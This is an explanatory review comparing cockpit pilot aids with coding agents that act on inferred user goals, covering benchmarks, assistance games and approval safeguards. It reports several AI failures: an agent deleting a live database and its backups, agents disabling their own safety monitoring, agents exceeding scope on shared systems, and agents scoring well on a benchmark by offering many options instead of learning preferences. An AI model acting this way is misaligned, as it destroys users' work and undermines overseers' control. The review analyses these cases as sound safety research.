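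PHI-3 received these results along with the pilot's current task, where the pilot was looking, text from the helicopter's manual and 28 rules for adapting the help. It then chose how much detail to include in the next instruction and whether to use text, speech, a virtual hand pointing to the control, or a combination. An overloaded pilot might see only the hand, while an underloaded one might get all three with extra information.

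Eight licensed pilots each completed the checks in three conditions. In one they used the checklist without guidance, apart from an alert when they made an error. In another the system chose the form of guidance at random, and in the third PHI-3 chose it. The results were mixed:

| Measure | PHI-3 compared with the checklist alone | PHI-3 compared with random guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory at the best level | More often | More often |
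| Attention at the best level | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Perception at the best level | More often | Less often |
| Errors | About 55% more | No significant difference |
| Time to finish | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The abstract and conclusion nevertheless report that the system shortened completion times. Times tended to be shorter, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.30 against the checklist and 0.40 against random guidance). *Digital Assistant in Aviation* (Causse, Imbert and colleagues, 2025), a review of assistants for pilots and air traffic controllers, repeats the claim about faster completion without mentioning the extra errors.

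The errors matter more than the workload results because checklists exist to prevent mistakes, and pilots made fewer mistakes without the guidance. Wen and colleagues suggest that the guidance made pilots complacent, which would explain why they felt comfortable with it while getting more steps wrong. That fits what the pilots said in interviews, but the experiment did not test it. The workload improvement is also less convincing than it looks, because the same brain-activity classifier both controlled the guidance and measured its success. The classifier produced ten readings a second from overlapping stretches of data, so if the analysis treated the readings as independent, it would have greatly overstated the certainty of the result.

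PHI-3 itself consistently confused problems of attention with problems of perception and had difficulty choosing suitable help for either. Language models have improved so much since then that this is weak evidence about what a current one would do. But a better model would not fix a wrong workload reading, and its more convincing guidance might make the same complacency worse.

### What recent assistants monitor

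Much of the recent work on cockpit assistants is about the pilot's mental state or attention rather than their goals. The review covers eight cockpit systems or families of systems, and the only one it describes as inferring the pilot's intentions is CASSY, from the 1990s. Four of the others had small tests with pilots in addition to AdaptiveCoPilot:

| Assistant | What it does | Pilots in the test | Main result |
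|---|---|---|---|
| FETA | Gives a spoken alert when a pilot neglects an instrument | 5 | Pilots looked more at the instruments, with mixed effects on flying and workload |
| HARVIS | Suggests a go-around when an approach is unstable | 7 | Better and faster go-around decisions, but no significant drop in workload |
| FOCUS | Uses light and vibration to calm the pilot, and directs attention | 5 | Pilots gave positive feedback |
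| Cognitive Shadow | Learns how a pilot decides whether to go around | 3 | Predicted about 89% of decisions with a separate model for each pilot |

The reviewers had helped develop several of the assistants they assessed, and these results are all preliminary because so few pilots took part.

FETA shows the limits of tracking gaze alone. It compared each pilot's gaze with the habits of 16 experienced airline pilots and gave an alert when the pilot had gone too long without checking an instrument. But a pilot may have good reason not to check the airspeed, for example when it is steady and something else needs attention. According to Causse and colleagues, Schwerd and Schulte later substantially reduced unnecessary alerts by also using flight data to check whether the lapse mattered. HARVIS similarly combines gaze and flight data. Both approaches treat neglect as a problem only when the aircraft's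 state makes it important, much as Zenyuh and colleagues had recommended after Pilot's Associate.

Cognitive Shadow comes closest to inferring intent. It uses 15 facts about the approach to predict whether a particular pilot will continue or go around, and notifies the pilot if they do something else. CAMA had also compared pilots with a model of their own habits. This comparison catches uncharacteristic decisions, but it would miss a bad habit, which would become part of the model. An unusual decision may also be the right response to something outside the 15 facts, so the notification works better as a question than as a correction.

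Researchers outside aviation are now working on the link between recognising a goal and deciding how to help. In *Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition*, a 2026 paper from the planning community, Shen, Hu and Zhang say that when and how an agent should assist is underexplored. Cockpit designers have had to answer that question since Pilot's Associate, and the Munich associate's three stages are one of the more fully developed answers. But that associate took its goals from the mission plan, while the published tests of FRICO covered its goal recogniser and its help for pilots separately.

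## What cockpit experience says about AI assistants that act on inferred goals, 2023–2026

An agent built on a language model has to infer a goal and act on it in the same run. The user types a short request. The model chooses an action, such as running a command or editing a file, reads the result and chooses the next one, sometimes for hundreds of steps. Many of these agents write software. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that users of its agent Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

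A typed request is a better clue to intent than a lever movement because the user is trying to be understood, but users leave things out. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS in which an agent was reportedly working on a test copy of a system. The instruction did not confine it to that copy, and the agent deleted the live database and its backups.

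Designers of cockpit aids had trained users, written procedures for much of the job, and a fixed list of possible tasks. Designers of general assistants lack these advantages, but a general assistant can hold a conversation, which most cockpit aids could not do.

### Hidden preferences

In *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a language model plays a traveller who wants help with a trip and hides several preferences about flights, hotels, cars or restaurants. A traveller who wants direct flights might mention only a tightly packed schedule. The agent can ask questions, search a database of options and recommend some.

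When each agent could recommend only one option for each part of the trip, the best model, GPT-4o, scored 0.33 out of 1. Claude 4 Sonnet uncovered 34% of preferences, the most of any model, but the simulated traveller had volunteered almost a quarter of those. These models are now well out of date, so their scores are weak evidence of how current agents would perform.

In a second version of the test, agents could recommend several options, and only the best one counted. GPT-4o's score rose to 0.71, although it had uncovered just 15% of the preferences. Claude 4 Sonnet uncovered 42% but scored 0.61. An agent can evidently score well by offering many options instead of finding out what the traveller wants. Similarly, ACTIN, the satellite program, could match more of the operators' purposes by linking each action to every suitable task.

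Researchers have since used the travel task for training. *UserRL* (2025) turned it into a practice environment, and *InfoPO* (2026) used that environment to study how agents balance gathering information with completing the task.

### Missing goals and missing limits

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 48 practical tasks, such as transcribing audio or setting the permissions on a directory. Each task had one complete set of instructions and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the restrictions were ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses (the software that gives a model tools and manages what it reads). This made 20,160 runs, each limited to five minutes.

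The researchers checked whether the agent finished the original task and whether it respected all the original restrictions:

| Instructions | Finished | Respected restrictions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
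| Restrictions ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Restrictions missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The results for missing goals make the agents look worse than they were. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask what the user wanted counted as not finishing. The scores in the last row are also harsh, because agents were judged by rules that the request no longer contained.

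Even so, missing goals and missing restrictions clearly have different effects. An agent without a goal often can't finish, so somebody will notice the problem. An agent without the restrictions finishes as often as before, and the user may see nothing wrong. Agents also rarely asked about restrictions. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every run that asked a question had gone as well as a run with complete instructions, success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% with a missing goal, but would have reached only 3.2% with missing restrictions.

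Agents have also misjudged their permissions in real work. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers OpenAI's disclosure that agents had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation, so it is too early to blame misread intent.

Ji and colleagues studied how agents act when an instruction makes the action roughly clear but not its target. They wrote 2,208 instructions for 69 kinds of software maintenance work, such as deleting an old branch (a separate line of changes to a program). Some instructions named the exact branch, while others used a phrase like "the old one" that fitted several branches. Five combinations of model and harness carried out the instructions with human confirmation switched off.

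The agents acted in 70.9% of runs when the instruction named a unique target, and still acted in 59.5% when the target was vaguest. Among the runs in which they acted, the share that did the right thing and nothing more fell from 67.9% to 8.6%. Most of the models were small, and a stronger model might guess better, but no model can tell which branch the user meant if two fit the description equally well.

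The agents asked more questions as the target became less certain, but not steadily more as the purpose became vaguer. Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent with several candidate branches has an obvious question to ask, while one with a vague purpose has no obvious place to start. A cockpit program with four possible explanations for raising the landing gear would always have had an obvious question to ask, because engineers had listed the explanations in advance.

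### When to ask

Asking is worthwhile when the expected harm from a wrong guess outweighs the burden of the question. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much asking helps. They removed details from tasks in three existing benchmarks to make 285 incomplete versions, and provided a simulated user who could supply the missing details if the agent asked.

On one set of 100 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 47% when it couldn't ask the user for missing information and 78% when it could. With complete instructions it succeeded on all of them, but this was guaranteed because the researchers had kept only tasks that it and two other models could do. The 22-point gap between 78% and 100% is more informative. The agent could have got the missing information from the user, but it either didn't ask or didn't make good use of the answer.

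The share of attempts that included a question varied greatly between models. On that set, it was 97% for GPT-5.2, which gained 32 points, and 50% for Gemini 3 Flash, which gained 21. On a set of programming tasks, it was 81% for GPT-5.2, which gained 22 points, and 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gained nothing. Frequent questions look like the better policy here, but the user was simulated and didn't tire of them as a real user might.

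Pu and colleagues also told Claude Sonnet 4.5 how busy the user was, using a note of two or three sentences in its instructions. When the note described someone sitting beside the model and waiting to help, it asked 266 questions in 300 attempts, and its average progress on the tasks rose by 25.6 points. When the note described a busy executive, the model asked 124 questions and its average progress rose by 16.7 points.

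Interruptions can be very disruptive even when nobody is in danger. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which programmers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes while working on architecture or security. A question from an AI assistant that takes five seconds to answer may therefore delay the work by much longer.

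Prompting alone does not seem to make a model ask good questions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They instead trained a small model with two rewards, one based on how much the user's reply raised the probability of the right answer and the other on whether the query was ambiguous. This model beat the strongest rival method on three question-answering benchmarks.

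*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses a similar measure. It treats the user's reply as evidence in a Bayesian update and scores a question by how much the exchange raises the probability assigned to the user's true goal. Both methods require knowing the right answer during training, which a benchmark supplies but a recorded conversation with a real user may not.

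There is less evidence about when an agent should ask a question during a long task. According to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), most benchmarks of long tasks do not vary the timing. Asking early avoids wasted work, but an agent that has explored the task first may ask a more precise question.

### Help that nobody requested

Some programming assistants offer help without waiting for a request, as the Office Assistant did. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of one at JetBrains, which makes programming tools. Fifteen professional developers used it in their normal work for five days, and it offered suggestions about code quality 229 times.

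The offers came at three moments. Developers opened 52% of the offers that came after they committed a change, meaning they had saved finished work to the project's history. They opened 46% of those that followed an unclear request to the AI. They opened 31% of those that came just after they turned down an edit by the AI, and actively dismissed 62%. One developer compared these last offers to advertising.

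This fits what pilots had said about being interrupted while busy. It also suggests that an assistant can improve its timing without getting better at inferring the user's goal, because a commit is a definite event that usually marks the end of a job. The Georgia Tech programs relied on events for the same reason.

The study is limited because opening a suggestion isn't the same as using it, and only 27% of the developers rated the suggestions as reliable. Active use also fell from 18 computers on the first day to 8 on the fifth. But other work suggests the same thing. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity* cites a study with 65 participants in which 90% preferred an assistant that took account of what they were doing, against 47% for a persistent version. It also cites a two-month trial in which better-timed code suggestions raised acceptance from 4.9% to 18.6%.

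Whether users welcome unrequested help depends on the kind of work as well as the timing. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), users generally liked such help with designing a task, restructuring code and debugging, but they differed in which parts they wanted to do themselves, and help with those parts often disrupted their work.

### Assistance games

The agents in these studies usually start from an instruction and have to notice for themselves that something is missing. An assistance game builds the uncertainty into the problem. A person and an assistant share a score, but only the person knows what earns points, so the assistant has to learn this from what the person does while helping.

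Suppose the two are building a house from blocks, and the assistant doesn't know whether a wall ten blocks long should be three or four blocks high. Placing a correct block or removing a wrong one earns a point, while placing a wrong block or removing a correct one loses a point. The assistant thinks there is a 0.60 probability that the wall should be four blocks high. Each block it adds to the fourth row is worth 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 points on average, so it builds the row.

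The person then breaks one of the new blocks. Someone who wants a low wall is much more likely to do this than someone who wants a high one and has slipped. With invented numbers, Bayes' rule gives:

| Wanted height | Before | Chance of breaking the block | Before × chance | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 blocks | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.120 | 0.91 |
| 4 blocks | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.012 | 0.09 |

The person corrects one block by breaking it, without explaining anything. Removing each of the other nine is now worth 0.91 − 0.09 = 0.82 points on average, so the assistant removes them too.

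Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an assistant that acts on inferred goals in a version of the building game Minecraft. Their game had more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals, whereas earlier work on assistance games had used fewer than 20. They trained a neural network to predict the person's next actions and the points each move would earn, and a search program used those predictions to plan ahead.

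The first test paired the assistant with a simulated builder that imitated human players. Working alone, the builder completed 70.8% of a house on average and took 200 actions, each placing or breaking a block. With the assistant, the pair completed 79.8% and the builder took 158 actions. An assistant trained by a standard reinforcement learning method, without the separate predictions, gave no useful help. Real people also needed fewer actions with the new assistant, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

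The game is easier for an assistant than a cockpit in two ways. The person's goal never changes, so the assistant never has to detect that they have abandoned a plan. Mistakes are also easy to undo. Removing a wrong block earns back the point it lost, so a bad guess does little harm beyond the wasted time. The assistant in the example could therefore reasonably build a whole row when it was only 60% sure.

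The method also needs a good model of how people behave. If people often broke blocks by accident, the figure of 0.02 would be too low, and the assistant would demolish walls they wanted to keep.

### Show the inferred goal

Helicopter pilots gave high ratings to a display of the tasks the computer had inferred for them. A coding agent can offer a similar check by writing out its plan before it starts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. Users evidently read the plans and find things to change. The lower rate for single actions does not by itself show that users review them less carefully, because most are harmless and even a careful reviewer would approve them.

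An AI assistant's plan is harder to check than the helicopter display, which showed four short lines taken from a fixed list of tasks. The crew had trained on those tasks and could recognise a wrong one at a glance. Someone who has never studied programming may approve a plan without understanding which step is wrong.

An assistant can also infer the right goal but wrongly assume what it is allowed to do. In one AM-Bench task, an agent must produce a schedule without reading certain protected profiles. If the request omits that restriction, an assistant that displays its goal as "produce the schedule" is accurate, but the display does nothing to prevent the violation. The assistant would have to show which files and systems it believes it may use. Cockpit designers had less need for this because they decided in advance what the aid could access.

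### Make correction cheap

The helicopter crews could replace a wrongly inferred task by pressing a button, while the crew at Nagoya knew the autopilot was in the wrong mode but could not get it out of that mode. Conversation should make correction even easier, since a user can state a goal that isn't on any predefined list and explain the reason for it.

People who use coding agents a lot seem to rely on correcting them. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code interrupted it in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let it act without approving each step in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Experienced users may also give the agent harder work, which would by itself lead to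 more interruptions.

The agent can also start the correction by asking for clarification. Claude stopped to do this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not have stopped at the right moments.

An agent can misread a correction given in words just as it misread the first request, whereas pressing the button replaced the task and left nothing to interpret. Pu and colleagues had a language model review the attempts in which agents asked questions. It classified the user's answer as misinterpreted in 30% of these attempts by GPT-5.2 and 8% of those by Gemini 3 Flash.

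Quick corrections also help only if someone is watching. A helicopter crew sits in front of the display for the whole flight, but a Claude Code user may step away. By early 2026, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's turns lasted more than 45 minutes, so a user could return half an hour after the damage was done.

### Demand more certainty before acts that are hard to undo

The confidence needed to act on an inferred goal rises with the harm a mistake would do, and British aircrew likewise gave an aid less freedom over route changes than over monitoring. The same reasoning applies to coding agents, but the agents that Ji and colleagues tested did not appear to follow it. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have been contained, and in 64.0% when it would have affected a shared or live system. The test was fairly coarse because the instructions signalled only two levels of danger,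 but the difference was small for all five combinations of model and harness.

The agents went beyond the intended scope most often in work where the consequences could spread furthest. They did so in 60% of runs that involved deploying software or directing traffic, and in 77% of those that involved shared infrastructure. For other kinds of work, the figure ranged from 14% to 38%. The infrastructure figure is rough because it is based on few tasks.

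Developers can make an agent ask a person first if it doesn't become more careful by itself. Anthropic tested this safeguard with 1,053 paid testers, who approved or refused a coding agent's commands as it worked. When Anthropic replaced an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous one, only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check called auto mode, which uses a separate classifier to judge each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

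The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Its data from real use are also hard to interpret, because users chose their own mode and those who chose manual approval may have been doing different work. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

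The decline over a session is still persuasive, because it is what one would expect if people stop reading requests that are nearly always safe. People are more likely to read a confirmation properly if confirmations are rare. Keeping them rare seems possible, since Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of its agents' actions through its programming interface were irreversible.

Picking out those few actions is harder than it was in a cockpit. Lockheed's engineers could go through a finite list of actions and decide which needed permission. A coding agent can run almost any command, and the same command may be harmless on a test copy and disastrous on the live system. Auto mode partly addresses this by checking, for example, whether code is about to go to a private or a public destination. It still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment.

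### Do not judge a departure from the expected plan to be an error

About 97% of the actions that GT-CATS could not interpret were not pilot errors. There is much less evidence from AI assistants, and most of it comes from the JetBrains study. That assistant treated a declined edit as a sign that the developer still needed help, and the developers dismissed most of the resulting offers. Some also complained that suggestions did not account for the reasons behind their design choices. One had repeated some code because the program needed the repetition, and the assistant had treated it as a flaw.

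Requirements can also change during a task. Such changes accounted for 5% of the interruptions in Anthropic's data, a small share but too large to treat as mistakes.

The assistance game shows a better way to handle an unexpected action. When the person broke a block, a program that checked actions against a four-block wall would have reported an error. The assistant instead estimated how likely the action was under each goal, and inferred that the person probably wanted a lower wall. It also kept a probability of 0.09 that the person had broken the block by accident. This matters because an assistant that treated every action as deliberate would never warn anyone about a file deleted by accident.

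The same mistake can occur in benchmarks for agents. AM-Bench counts a task as unfinished if the agent stops to ask, and Ji and colleagues concede that their tests may occasionally give no credit for a defensible action other than the one they defined as safe.

The lesson is weaker where a written rule exists for good reason. If a user asks an agent to turn off a company's backups, the departure from normal practice is worth raising even if the user means it. An airliner's computer could only warn the crew or stay silent, but a conversational assistant can ask whether the user intended the departure. In most other work, the assistant has no flight plan or checklist to compare the user's actions with, so it may infer that the user has departed from a plan they never had.
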